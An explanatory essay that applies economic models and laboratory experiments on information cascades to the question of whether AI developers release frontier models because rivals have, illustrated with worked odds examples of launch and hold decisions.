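# Deployment cascades: when AI developers treat rivals' model releases as evidence of acceptable risk

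## When a rival's launch counts as evidence of safety

A deployment cascade is a run of AI releases in which each developer launches because others have launched, whatever its own safety tests found. The idea comes from economists who worked out in the early 1990s how people who reason carefully can still copy one another into a shared mistake, usually called an information cascade. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether AI developers behave this way, but the theory specifies the conditions this would require, and some of those conditions resemble the way AI companies release their products.

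The developers discussed here build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Before a release, staff and outside contractors check whether the model gives real help to somebody trying to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, how easily users can get round its safeguards, and whether it sticks to its instructions. Most of the large developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards before release. Managers compare the test results with the framework and decide whether to launch the model or hold it.

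After a launch, rivals can usually soon buy access and try the product, and they can read the system card, in which the developer reports some of its test results. They don't see the results the developer left out, tests of versions it never shipped, or doubts that people raised in meetings. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on whether competing firms could sustain a slower pace of development, similarly assumes that rivals observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. Even within a company, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), safety researchers' concerns may never reach the people who decide on deployment, or may fail to persuade them. A launch therefore shows that a company's managers decided to release the product, but it is only indirect evidence of what the testers found.

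A rival's launch is some evidence of safety. Suppose a developer's tests on a new model come back worrying, and a competitor has just released a model of about the same ability. The competitor ran tests too, and its managers, who presumably want a disaster no more than anyone else does, saw the results and released the model. It is reasonable to give that decision some weight. The problem arises when several developers in a row give their rivals' launches enough weight to override their own test results.

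Rivals can learn from both a launch and the months that follow it, and the two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. When a model passes its evaluations and goes into use without incident, developers treat this as validation of both the model and the evaluations, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Months without incident would be evidence of safety even if the developer had decided to launch by tossing a coin. The decision to launch is evidence only to the extent that the developer knew something and acted on it. Rivals can observe that decision on the first day, before anything has had time to go wrong, which matters for a fast-follow release (a launch made soon after a rival's launch of comparable capability). An information cascade, in the economists' sense, comes from observing others' decisions alone, not their outcomes.

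### The models of 1992

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, introduces the problem with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one after another and choose between them. Everyone starts out thinking A is 51 percent likely to be the better one. Each person also has a private tip, which may be wrong, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to arrive first and chooses A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. That tip and her own cancel, so she falls back on the 51 percent and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whichever tip she had, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. Everyone eats at A, although the hundred tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

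If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have seen the disagreement and gone to B, and everyone after them would have followed. So the second person's sensible choice harms everyone behind her, which Banerjee calls the herd externality. The second person has no reason to consider this harm, since it doesn't affect her own dinner.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a model simple enough to solve by hand. People decide in a fixed order whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each person gets a private signal that is right with probability p, where p is more than one half, and sees every earlier decision but none of the earlier signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

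The first person follows her signal, so the second can infer it from her decision. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice, and if it disagrees, he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. The third person knows that the first signal was good and that the second probably was too, although the second person may have had a bad signal and adopted because of the coin toss. Together these outweigh one bad signal of her own, so she adopts whatever her signal is, and the cascade has begun. The fourth person knows that she would have adopted anyway, so he learns nothing from her decision and adopts for the same reason she did. A thousand more people may adopt in the same way, and their decisions would still rest on only the first two people's signals.

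How often does the crowd end up right? Take the case in which adopting is the correct choice. The first person adopts if her signal is good (probability p). The second then adopts if his is good as well (p), or if it is bad and the coin falls that way ((1 − p)/2). The chance that both adopt is therefore p(p + 1)/2. With probability p(1 − p) the two part ways, their signals cancel, and the third person starts afresh as if nobody had gone before. Dividing by the chance that they do not part ways, which is 1 − p + p², gives the long-run result:

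P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

When each person's private signal is right 70 percent of the time, people who see only earlier choices end up choosing correctly about 75 percent of the time. That is only five percentage points better than deciding alone. If people could also see one another's signals, later arrivals would almost always be right. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of this research, that people who see only actions always get less than half of the improvement they would get from seeing all the signals. At 70 percent accuracy, they get less than a fifth of it.

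Cascades also start early. Even when signals are barely better than chance, the probability that none has started after ten people is below 0.1 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that, under mild conditions, some cascade almost surely begins whenever private signals can take only a limited number of values. The exception, which the survey credits to Smith and Sørensen, is when some private signals can be arbitrarily strong. Someone then eventually gets evidence strong enough to break with the crowd, so a wrong cascade does not last. It is hard to say whether AI safety tests ever produce such evidence. According to the survey, nobody could tell from data whether such signals are extremely rare or do not exist.

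### Acting alike for other reasons

That survey defines a herd as everyone doing the same thing from some point on. Herding can happen without a cascade, since developers would also act alike if all the test results were public and they had the same good evidence. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues lists other causes of uniform behaviour: penalties for deviating, payoffs that rise when others make the same choice, a preference for conformity, and conversation in which early movers explain their reasons.

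Competitive payoffs are the obvious alternative explanation for why AI developers follow a rival's launch. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory race in which one player's unsafe move made the other more likely to move unsafely too. It suggests this happens because playing safe becomes a disadvantage once a competitor is gaining speed. Players can respond to that disadvantage without learning anything about how dangerous the unsafe move is, so someone who saw only their moves would have trouble telling this from a cascade.

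"A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades" (1992) chooses examples in which people decide in sequence, combine private information with what they see others do, and face no penalties or payoffs that push everyone the same way. It then checks whether behaviour matches the real merits of the choice only loosely, whether it is easily upset, and whether some people ignore their private information. AI releases fit the condition on sequence well enough but fail the one on payoffs, though the paper allows that a cascade can still determine which action prevails when payoffs favour uniformity. The decisive symptom would be a developer setting aside its own contrary evidence, which is also the symptom outsiders are least likely to see.

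### A release example

Suppose that models reach a new capability level, such as the ability to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Releasing a model at that level is either safe or unsafe, and the answer is the same for every developer. Before testing, every developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that release is safe, which is odds of 4:1. Each developer then runs its own test, which is right 75 percent of the time. A pass is therefore three times as likely if release is safe as if it is unsafe, and the reverse is true of a fail. This factor of three is the test's likelihood ratio. A developer multiplies its odds of safety by three after a pass and divides them by three after a fail.

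The harm from a bad launch is nine times the benefit of a good one, so launching is worthwhile only if the developer is at least 90 percent sure the launch will be good.

| What the developer has seen | Odds before its own test | If its test is a pass | If its test is a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4:1 | 12:1, launch | 4:3, hold |
| One launch | 12:1 | 36:1, launch | 4:1, hold |
| Two launches | 36:1 | 108:1, launch | 12:1, launch |
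| One hold | 4:3 | 4:1, hold | 4:9, hold |

The first developer launches only if its test is a pass, so if it launches, the second starts from odds of 12:1. If the second developer's own test is a fail, the odds drop to 4:1 and it holds. If it launches as well, the third developer starts from 36:1. A fail would then lower the third developer's odds only to 12:1, which is above the bar, so it would launch anyway. The fourth and every later developer would also launch after a fail. The third developer would not be careless in launching, since it would have taken full account of its own result and two passes outweigh one fail.

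If the first developer holds, the second infers a fail and starts from odds of 4:3. Even a pass of its own lifts the odds only to 4:1, so it holds too, and the third is in the same position. One hold therefore starts a cascade of holds, while a cascade of launches takes two launches, because the bar for launching is high. The caution is often misplaced, since at odds of 4:3 the level that everybody is avoiding is safe in four cases out of seven. In the remaining sequence, a launch followed by a hold, the pass and the fail cancel and the next developer starts again from 4:1.

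We can use that last case to calculate where the industry ends up. Let x be the probability that a safe level ends in a run of launches. The first developer must get a pass, which has probability 3/4. The second then either gets a pass (3/4), which starts the run, or a fail (1/4), which returns everyone to the start. So x = 3/4 × (3/4 + x/4), which gives x = 9/13, or about 69 percent. At an unsafe level the probability of a pass is 1/4, so x = 1/4 × (1/4 + 3x/4), which gives x = 1/13, or about 8 percent. In 13 cases out of 16, the first two developers' decisions determine what all the others do.

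A developer late in the queue launches at one unsafe level in thirteen, compared with one in four if it relied on its own test. If a good launch counts as a gain of 1 and a bad launch as a loss of 9, a developer deciding alone gains 0.15 per capability level on average, while one that follows the crowd gains about 0.42, which is why sensible developers copy. If everyone could read all the test results from a long queue, the average would come close to 0.8, because developers would launch at nearly every safe level and almost no unsafe one.

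Most of that difference comes from tests that nobody acts on. In an extreme case, the first two developers get passes and the next eight get fails. Anyone who could read all ten results, such as a government testing body, would put the odds at about 182:1 against safety. Each of the eight sees only two earlier tests and its own, puts the odds at 12:1 in favour of safety, and launches. In this setting the eight also had no reason to test, since neither result could have changed what they did. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the point more generally in their survey: once gathering private evidence takes any money or effort, people late in a sequence stop gathering it. Real developers have other reasons to test, such as fixing what they find, so they would probably not stop altogether, but they might well spend less time on tests whose results could no longer stop a release.

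### If rivals could also watch the outcomes

In the example, nobody finds out whether a launch did harm. The theory changes a good deal if developers can observe this. *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) studies people who see how things turned out for those before them, but not what those people chose. *Learning from Others’ Outcomes* (Wolitzky, 2018) studied a related case in which people choose between a safe option and a risky one. In the newer model, people may still reach a point where they ignore their own signals, but learning continues because each new outcome carries information about the world even when everyone is making the same choice.

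Learning can fail for a different reason, which the two economists call confounding. In their example, a parent sees few sick children in the neighbourhood. The disease may be mild, or it may be highly infectious and most families have vaccinated. The right decision for the parent's own child depends on which is true. A quiet year after an AI release is similarly ambiguous. The model may be harmless, or its developer may have added strong safeguards that competitors cannot see. Better private information can make this worse, because when other people have accurate signals of their own, it is harder to guess what they did and so harder to learn from the outcome.

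The theoretical model assumes that outcomes are informative whichever choice people make. This assumption fails for AI releases because an unreleased system has no outcome in the world. An incident can correct a mistaken run of launches, but nothing comparable corrects a mistaken run of decisions not to launch, because nobody sees that the systems would have done no harm. The survey describes a similar trap even where everybody's results are visible, in which people can settle on a decent option and never try the better one.

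### What the example takes for granted

Each developer in the example decides once, in a fixed order, between two choices, but real developers release repeatedly and choose when. In a model by Zhang that the survey describes, people know how good their own information is but not how good anyone else's is. Everyone waits until the best-informed person moves, and then the rest follow at once. A burst of releases soon after a leader's launch would fit that pattern, but it would also fit a race for customers.

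Developers can also release models to varying degrees, which should reduce the loss of information. Banerjee attributes this loss to choices that are coarser than the evidence behind them, and conjectures that it would typically disappear if people could adjust their choices as finely as their beliefs. A developer that opens a model to fifty vetted customers reveals more about its doubts than one that can only launch the model or hold it back.

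The tests in the example are independent, so two passes count as two pieces of evidence. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* notes that developers assess their systems with standardized evaluation suites. Two developers that use the same suite may miss the same problems, and in the extreme case their two tests provide only as much evidence as one. The correct odds after both launch are then 12:1, and a third developer that fails its own, separate test should lower them to 4:1 and hold. If it wrongly treats the two launches as independent evidence, it puts the odds at 12:1 after its failed test and launches.

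This also assumes that the developers' tests are equally good. If everyone instead believes that the first developer's test is right at least 87 percent of the time, a single launch is enough to start a cascade, because the second developer will launch even if its own test result is a fail. The survey calls such a first developer a fashion leader. Everyone then relies on that one test, no matter how many other developers run their own.

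The example assumes that every company has the same stakes. A company with little to lose may be willing to launch at even odds. Starting from 4:1, it would launch whether the model passed or failed the test, since a fail still leaves the odds at 4:3. Its launch is therefore no evidence of safety. But a cautious rival that mistakenly thinks it requires 9:1 will move from 4:1 to 12:1 after seeing the launch. To interpret a launch correctly, a developer has to know how much risk the other company was willing to take.

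The example assumes that holds are visible, which is probably where it departs furthest from the industry. Everyone notices a launch, but a company may shelve a model without the public ever learning of it. Suppose three developers test, get fails and hold out of sight. A fourth sees no launches, gets a pass and launches, and a fifth also gets a pass and launches. A sixth developer that sees two launches and assumes it is third in line puts the odds at 36:1, but the five tests together support only 4:3. A careful developer would allow for holds it cannot see, but it would have to guess how many there were.

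According to the survey, Guarino, Harmgart and Huck modelled a case like this, in which people see only how many others have adopted and don't know their own place in the queue. Rejection cascades then cannot start, and with enough people an adoption cascade is certain, whether or not adopting is the right choice. Herrera and Hörner found that rejection cascades become possible again when people have some sense of how late they are, because few adoptions by a late date suggest that others considered adopting and declined. AI companies have some sense of how late they are. If a competitor's model was due in spring and has not appeared by autumn, its rivals may guess that something delayed it, though they will not know whether the reason was safety, cost or a disappointing product.

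Finally, nobody in the example loses anything by holding while others launch. Under competitive pressure a developer does lose something, so it requires lower odds of safety before launching. If the required odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, a developer that starts from 4:1 and gets a fail will launch at 4:3, even if it draws no conclusions from what its rivals did.

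## What experiments show about people who follow others against their own evidence

The 1992 models assume that people correctly weigh their own evidence and what they can infer from others. Economists have since tested this in laboratories, mostly by paying students to guess which of two urns a ball came from. They have found two errors with opposite effects. Many people trust their own evidence more than they should, which makes cascades rarer and shorter. Some people also count each imitator as independent evidence, which makes them far too confident that the crowd is right.

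### The urn game

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the theory into a simple game. One urn holds two balls marked a and one marked b, and the other holds two marked b and one marked a. The experimenter secretly picks an urn at random. Players take turns to draw a ball from it in private, put it back and announce which urn they think it is, and the experimenter pays everyone who guesses right. Each player hears all the earlier guesses but sees only their own ball.

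In Anderson and Holt's experiment, each ball pointed to the right urn two times in three. If the first two players guessed A, the odds were 4:1 in favour of A, so a third player who drew a b should still have guessed A, at odds of 2:1. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses lined up like this. Players were paid for being right and not for agreeing, so competitive payoffs can't have caused the cascades, though a taste for conformity could have. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2018) note in *How fragile are information cascades?* that many participants departed from the rational choice, often by going with their own ball.

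Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, ran the same game with groups of five or six players over fifteen rounds. In 52 decisions, a student's own ball conflicted with the overall balance of evidence, and in 47 of these the student went against the ball. Twelve of those 47 guesses, about a quarter, were wrong even though the players had reasoned well. The theory predicts slightly more wrong guesses, since a player who correctly follows the crowd at odds of 2:1 will be wrong a third of the time.

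Test results come in degrees, unlike a ball that is either an a or a b, so a developer might ignore a mildly worrying result but still be ready to act on an alarming one. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, built a game that can detect whether people would still act on strong enough evidence of their own. Each player's signal is a number from a continuous range, and the task is to predict whether everyone's numbers add up to more or less than zero. A player sees what earlier players chose and then, before seeing her own number, names the cutoff above which she will predict "more". If she puts the cutoff at either end of the range, she will make the same prediction whatever her number is, and she is in a cascade. If she puts it anywhere inside the range, she is still using her own evidence, even if she makes the same prediction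 as everyone before her.

To tell the two cases apart in a run of launches, an observer would need to know what test result would have made each developer hold back its release. A company that writes that threshold into its safety framework before testing, and keeps to it, has in effect stated its cutoff.

### How strong the evidence from others must be

The students in the simple urn game followed others readily, but people in the wider run of experiments were much less willing to do so. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments of this kind, enough to estimate which guess was more often right in each situation, given the mistakes that earlier players actually made. A player who wants to be right should go against her own signal whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average player did so only when the signal was at least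 twice as likely to be wrong as right. When following others was the better choice, players earned 53 percent of what they could have earned, barely more than they would have got by choosing at random.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues reworked this analysis in 2013 with what they considered a better measure of success. According to FORRT's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, they confirmed that players fall short of rational behaviour, but by a significantly smaller margin. It is therefore clearer that players fall short than by how much.

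Some of the stubbornness is sensible, because the textbook calculation assumes that the first two players always followed their own ball, and real players make mistakes. Alevy and colleagues estimated how often players made mistakes at each place in the queue, and used this to calculate what a third player with a b ball should believe after hearing two guesses of A. In the textbook calculation, A has a 67 percent chance of being right. Allowing for mistakes, the chance was 59 percent among students and 51 percent among professional traders, so a trader in that position had almost no reason to prefer either guess. Traders in that position guessed A 54 percent of the time and students 83 percent. An AI developer has the same reason to be cautious about following its rivals if it doubts that they based their launches on their tests.

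People may also stick to their own evidence to help those who choose after them. Christoph March reports an experiment with two parallel lines of players, in which later players could learn from the choices made in only one line. When the incentive to follow others was moderately weak, players in the visible line went against their own evidence less often than players in the hidden one. They seem to have accepted slightly worse guesses to pass on what they knew. A company is unlikely to accept a worse decision to inform its competitors.

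People who act on their own evidence reveal it to everyone else, even when they do so by mistake. In *Self-correcting information cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the game with long lines of players. Cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, and when one replaced another, the change was usually from the wrong answer to the right one. They also found strong evidence that players gave their own signals too much weight.

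The release example shows how much this could matter. A third developer that fails its own test still launches, because the odds are 12:1 and the bar is 9:1. Suppose instead that developers behave like Weizsäcker's average player and want twice the usual odds before going against their own result. After a fail, the bar is then 18:1 and the third developer holds. Others can now infer its test result from its decision, so a run of launches starts only after a lead of three passes instead of two, while a single hold is still enough to start a run of holds. If everyone understands this, the chance that an unsafe capability level ends in a run of launches falls from 1 in 13 to 1 in 40. For a safe level, the chance falls only from 69 percent to 67.5 percent. A moderate bias towards one's own tests would therefore make the industry as a whole safer.

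Peres and colleagues calculate how much independence is ideal for a group. In their model, some players ignore everyone else and act only on their own signal, and nobody knows which ones. With too few of these players, a wrong cascade can last forever, while too many keep the error rate up through their own mistakes. Ideally, the chance that a player acts alone shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the player's place in line, and the error rate then shrinks at the same pace. When signals are right 75 percent of the time, as in the release example, the formula implies that the first 14 players should all act only on their own signals. The formula describes very long lines, so 14 is only a rough guide, but there are probably fewer than 14 frontier developers in line at any capability level.

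### Traders and students

Results from students may not carry over to people who judge risk for a living. Alevy and colleagues compared 54 undergraduates with 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade. When the ball a player drew conflicted with the balance of evidence, students went against the ball 61 percent of the time and traders 49 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups earned similar amounts after adjusting for their different rates of pay.

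In a harder version of the game, one urn held six a balls and one b, and the other held five a balls and two b. An a is very weak evidence for the first urn, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, while a b favors the second with a ratio of 2 and outweighs three a's. Counting the guesses on each side therefore sometimes gives the wrong answer. Both groups struggled in those cases, and players chose correctly 44 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent elsewhere. But following others misled the traders less often. When students correctly followed the balance of evidence against their own ball, 25 of their 99 guesses turned out wrong, compared with 8 of 66 for the traders.

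The traders were more willing to follow when the players ahead of them had guessed sensibly in earlier rounds, but the students were not. The traders also improved with practice. Between the first three rounds and the last three, the rate at which they joined wrong cascades fell from 13 to 2 percent, and the rate at which they joined right ones rose from 24 to 46 percent. The students' rates did not change significantly. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite this experiment in their survey as a case of investors following other people's incorrect actions over their own signals, which happened in only 18 of the traders' 825 decisions.

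It is unclear whether AI developers could learn as the traders did. The experimenters revealed the right urn after every round, so traders could soon tell whose guesses were worth following. Developers rarely find out so quickly or clearly whether a rival's launch was a mistake.

### Counting imitators as fresh evidence

People who give each predecessor too little weight can still treat too many of them as independent evidence. In 2010 Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a theory of naive herding, in which each person assumes that every earlier choice reflects only that chooser's private evidence. Such a person overlooks that earlier choosers were also watching those before them, and so counts the same early evidence again each time somebody copies an earlier choice.

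Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, looked for this error with a task that needs only addition. Each participant sees a private number and enters an estimate of the sum of that number and all the earlier participants' numbers. Suppose the first three people have 3, 2 and 4. The first enters 3 and the second enters 5. The third should add her 4 to the last entry and get 9, because the 5 already includes the 3. If she adds both earlier entries to her own number, she gets 12. When participants moved one at a time, 75 percent did the sum correctly. The other 25 percent neglected the overlap, which caused too much imitation and mild losses.

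Overlap is harder to remove when several people act at once. Suppose four people enter their sums simultaneously in each round. In the second round, each of them correctly adds a private number to the total of the first four. A person in the third round who adds up the second-round entries has counted the first four numbers four times, and has to subtract their total three times to get the right answer. A developer faces the same problem when its rivals have launched within weeks of one another after watching the same leader.

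In the release example, a naive developer that sees five launches triples the odds of safety after each one, from 4:1 to 972:1. A rational developer learns nothing from the last three launches and stays at 36:1. Both would launch after failing one test of their own, so an outsider who saw them launch couldn't tell which was which. A second independent fail would take the rational developer down to 4:1, and it would not launch. The naive developer would still be at 108:1 after two fails, and would keep launching until it had failed five tests.

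The two errors can also work together, so that scepticism delays a mistaken launch without preventing it. A developer might be sceptical of its rivals and multiply the odds by only 1.5 for each launch, but count every launch. After failing its own test, it would still hold back if it had seen four launches, since it would put the odds at 6.75:1. If it had seen five, it would put them at about 10:1 and launch, even though the last three launches gave it no information.

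### Which error a developer is more likely to make

On this evidence, a company with its own test team and a few visible rivals is more likely to trust its own results too much than too little. Players on average trusted their own evidence too much across Weizsäcker's 13 experiments, and only a minority in the addition task counted the same evidence twice. A company's own evidence is also much more detailed than a ball drawn from an urn, because its testers can examine what the model did, while a rival's launch shows only that the rival decided to release. Naive counting causes large errors only after many launches. A naive observer and a rational one agree after two launches, and after three the naive observer's odds are only three times too high.

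In the laboratory, however, the person who draws the ball also makes the guess, while in a company testers hold the evidence and managers make the decision. To a manager, a memo from the test team and a competitor's launch are both reports from somebody else, so managers may not hold on to the memo's evidence the way people in the laboratory hold on to evidence they drew themselves.

Players in these games also don't care which urn is the right one, but a developer that has spent a fortune on a model would much prefer to learn that it is safe. It may trust passing test results and look for reasons to doubt failing ones, and a rival's launch is a convenient reason. This bias would remove the protection calculated above, which depends on developers being reluctant to dismiss bad results.

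The stakes probably limit these experiments more than the use of students does. The traders followed others no more than the students did, and if anything relied more on their own signals. But the experimenters paid traders $4 for a correct guess and students $1, and neither sum is comparable to the harm a bad release could do. Wrong guesses in either direction also cost players the same amount, whereas releasing a harmful model may do far more damage than needlessly holding back a safe one. Students chose correctly about 6 percentage points more often when the experimenters framed the payoffs as losses for wrong guesses rather than gains for right ones, but the framing made no significant difference to the traders.

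Finally, the players in the urn games knew exactly how reliable a draw was, whereas developers don't know how reliable their own safety tests are, let alone their rivals' tests. A developer that suspects that its tests raise false alarms has a good reason to discount a failed test, and the more it doubts its tests, the fewer rival launches it takes to persuade it that the risk is acceptable.

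## How much new evidence breaks a cascade

An information cascade starts on little evidence, so a little more can end it. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues define a cascade as fragile if publishing one extra signal, of the kind each person receives privately, could make the next person's choice depend on her own signal again. In their basic model, every cascade is fragile, however long it has lasted.

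A cascade's length doesn't affect how much new evidence is needed to break it. In the release example, developers from the third onward launch regardless of their test results, so their launches add no evidence about safety. The odds of safety are still 36:1 after twenty launches, as they were after two.

### Two thresholds in the release example

When bad news becomes public after two or more launches, its effect depends on its likelihood ratio. That ratio is 3 for a published fail from a test that is as accurate as the developers' own and independent of them.

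| Public bad news after the launches | Odds before a developer's own test | If its test is a pass | If its test is a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36:1 | 108:1, launch | 12:1, launch |
| One published fail (ratio 3) | 12:1 | 36:1, launch | 4:1, hold |
| Two published fails (ratio 9) | 4:1 | 12:1, launch | 4:3, hold |
| Three published fails (ratio 27) | 4:3 | 4:1, hold | 4:9, hold |

Without any news, a developer whose model fails its test still puts the odds of safety at 12:1, above the 9:1 needed to launch. Bad news with a likelihood ratio above 4/3 lowers the odds below that bar. This can be weak evidence, like a type of report that would appear 42 percent of the time at an unsafe level and 30 percent of the time at a safe one. Developers then act on their own tests again, and rivals can infer the results from their decisions.

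A developer that gets a pass on its test puts the odds at 108:1, so only bad news with a likelihood ratio above 12 makes it hold. After such news, every developer holds regardless of its test result, so decisions again stop revealing those results.

Bad news with a ratio between 4/3 and 12 reopens the question without settling it. If the level is unsafe, a single published fail ends the mistaken run of launches in 9 cases out of 13, and the industry settles on holding. If the level is safe, a single published fail ends a sound run in 1 case out of 13. In the other cases, the launches resume. A run of holds is a little harder to break, because a developer with a passed test will launch only if the good news has a ratio of at least 9/4. A single published pass is still enough.

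A cascade can even end without any news. In an example from the survey, there is a 10 percent chance that the right answer is drawn again from scratch after a hundred people have chosen. That chance is enough to make the next person go back to following her own signal. In the release example, a chance of just over 5 percent is enough. New tools that users can connect to a model, or new ways round its safeguards, might well create that much doubt about whether earlier launches are still a guide.

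These thresholds apply to developers that know the later launches are uninformative. A naive developer that has seen five launches starts from odds of 972:1, so it will act on its own failed test only if the bad news has a ratio above 36, which would take four published test failures. It will hold after a passed test only if the ratio exceeds 324.

Competitive pressure raises the thresholds too. A developer that would launch at even odds, and has seen two launches by cautious rivals, ignores its own failed test unless the public news has a ratio above 12. The survey contrasts fragile cascades with uniform behaviour that penalties hold in place, which small shocks do not disturb. But a quick response to weak news does not prove that a cascade existed, because a developer that would launch at even odds and learns nothing from its rivals starts from 4:1, and its thresholds are also exactly 4/3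 and 12.

### Developers that still act on their own tests

New evidence can also come from inside the run, if a developer's own test result is strong enough to make it break with the others. At 36:1, a developer will hold if its result has a ratio above 4. This can't happen in the example, because its tests never give a ratio above 3. Real tests vary more, and watching a model break into a live network gives testers much stronger evidence than a low score on a questionnaire does.

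Smith and Sørensen proved that only arbitrarily strong private signals rule out a lasting mistake. When signals vary in strength but have a ceiling, the result may be what they call a limit cascade. Nobody ignores their own signal entirely, but breaking with the crowd takes an increasingly strong signal, and the crowd can still settle permanently on the wrong choice. Even with no ceiling, learning can be extremely slow.

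A few developers that ignore the crowd and follow their own tests would be a more dependable source of correction. Peres and colleagues' 1/t rule for how often players should act alone relies on counting the players who deviate. If tests are right 75 percent of the time, an independent developer holds three times in four during a mistaken run of launches, but only one time in four during a sound one. Later developers can compare the number of holds with what they would expect in each case, without knowing which developers are independent. At the ideal rate, the number of independent players grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

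These players have to ignore the crowd completely. Peres and colleagues point to an earlier model by Bernardo and Welch, in which some people overrate their own signals but still give some weight to what others did. In that model, the probability that a wrong cascade persists does not shrink to zero. In a more encouraging result from the survey, even slight overconfidence in the second person in a sequence improves the decisions of everyone after her, because she follows her own signal instead of tossing a coin.

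A long run of launches carries some information if some developers act independently. If one developer in ten always acts on its own test, and everyone knows this proportion, then during a run 97.5 percent of developers launch at a safe level and 92.5 percent at an unsafe one. Each additional launch is therefore slight evidence of safety. Eighteen additional launches have a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.6, which is less than that of one passed test. They raise the odds after twenty launches from 36:1 to about 93:1. A single published fail then no longer makes developers act on their own tests, so the run is no longer fragile by the survey's definition.

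In March's laboratory experiment, long cascades also accumulated substantial public information, which raised the players' earnings. Twenty launches by real companies therefore probably provide somewhat more evidence than two independent launches would, but far less than twenty independent launches would.

### Holds that nobody sees

Independent developers can correct a run of launches only if others notice when they hold back a release. If they hold back in secret, rivals can observe only that launches come slightly less often. In the case above, rivals would have to distinguish a launch rate of 97.5 percent from one of 92.5 percent, which nobody could do in an industry with a handful of frontier developers.

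Herrera and Hörner's *Biased Social Learning* (2012) works out what people should infer when refusals are invisible. In the model, people come across an investment opportunity at random times, and everyone can see who invests but not who declines. A long silence may mean that several people declined or that nobody came along. Each investment makes observers more optimistic at once, and silence then gradually makes them less so. As when refusals are visible, people can still settle on the wrong choice unless private signals can be arbitrarily strong. In one example, the strongest private signal has a ratio of 3, investing is worthwhile at even odds, and everyone starts at even odds. The paper's formula then implies about a 13 percent chance that nobody will ever invest in a good project.

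In the release example, suppose developers reach the new capability level at random, one every six months on average. About three and a half months without a launch then lower the odds of safety from 4:1 to 3:1. After that, even a developer with a passed test holds back, so launches stop regardless of further test results, and a safe level may stay unused.

Herrera and Hörner show that, under a technical condition on how private signals are distributed, somebody is more likely to invest eventually when refusals are hidden than when everyone can see them. This holds for both good and bad projects, and the average payoff is lower. Under the opposite condition, the results reverse. Nobody knows the distribution of AI developers' test results well enough to say which condition applies.

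In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck ran a laboratory test of the simpler model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck, in which players see only how many others have already invested. In a group of ten with signals that were right 70 percent of the time, a player with a bad signal should follow others only after seeing four investments, because a player who sees only two may be late in the queue, after most others have declined. Players followed visible investments less often than the theory predicts. They also read too much into the absence of investments. In the groups of ten and nineteen, players who saw no investments usually declined, although those with a good signal should always have invested. Overall, players invested no more than 40 percent of the time, compared with almost 60 percent in theory.

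If developers make the same mistakes, an industry with secret holds may be more cautious than the theory suggests, at least until the first launches appear. Publishing every hold would restore the information that secrecy removes, but could also spread mistaken holds. The survey cites research on patients who refused good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. Publishing the reasons for each hold would be safer, since rivals could check whether those reasons applied to their own models.

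### Good news that comes too early

Public information can make later decisions worse if it arrives before people have acted on their own information. In the survey's basic model, suppose private signals are right 70 percent of the time and somebody publishes a very slightly more accurate signal before anyone chooses. Everyone follows the published signal and ignores their own, so the crowd is right only slightly more than 70 percent of the time, instead of about 75 percent. Better public information leads people to disregard their own sooner, which the survey calls the principle of countervailing adjustment.

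The release example has a similar threshold. Suppose a testing body publishes its result before any developer decides. If its test is right just under 87 percent of the time, developers still act on their own tests after a published pass, and about 4 percent of unsafe levels end in a run of launches. If the test is right just over 87 percent of the time, a published pass is enough to make everyone launch, and that share rises to 13 percent. On the earlier scale, where a good launch is worth 1 and a bad one -9, the average gain per capability level falls from 0.57 to 0.46, even though the published test is more accurate. Both averages are still higher than the 0.42 that developers get without a published test. A sufficiently accurate published test would remove the problem, because private tests would add little.

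Changing the order in which people give their judgments also helps. According to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior so that the junior judges could not simply follow the senior ones. A testing body could likewise wait to publish its results until developers had recorded their own.

### Whether rivals believe the warning

The thresholds so far assume that rivals believe what a company discloses. In a race they have a reason to doubt it, since a company gains if its warning persuades competitors to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, models this problem with two competing AI labs. Each lab has a private early warning system and decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

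The model has two main results. The first is a "hysteresis trap", in which both labs require too high a level of risk before they act because they fear losing their position in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to produce coordinated action. The second is that a lab can undermine its rival's trust in any evidence they share by choosing what to reveal to make a warning look more severe. For a warning to be as credible as possible, rivals must be close to verifying the evidence themselves.

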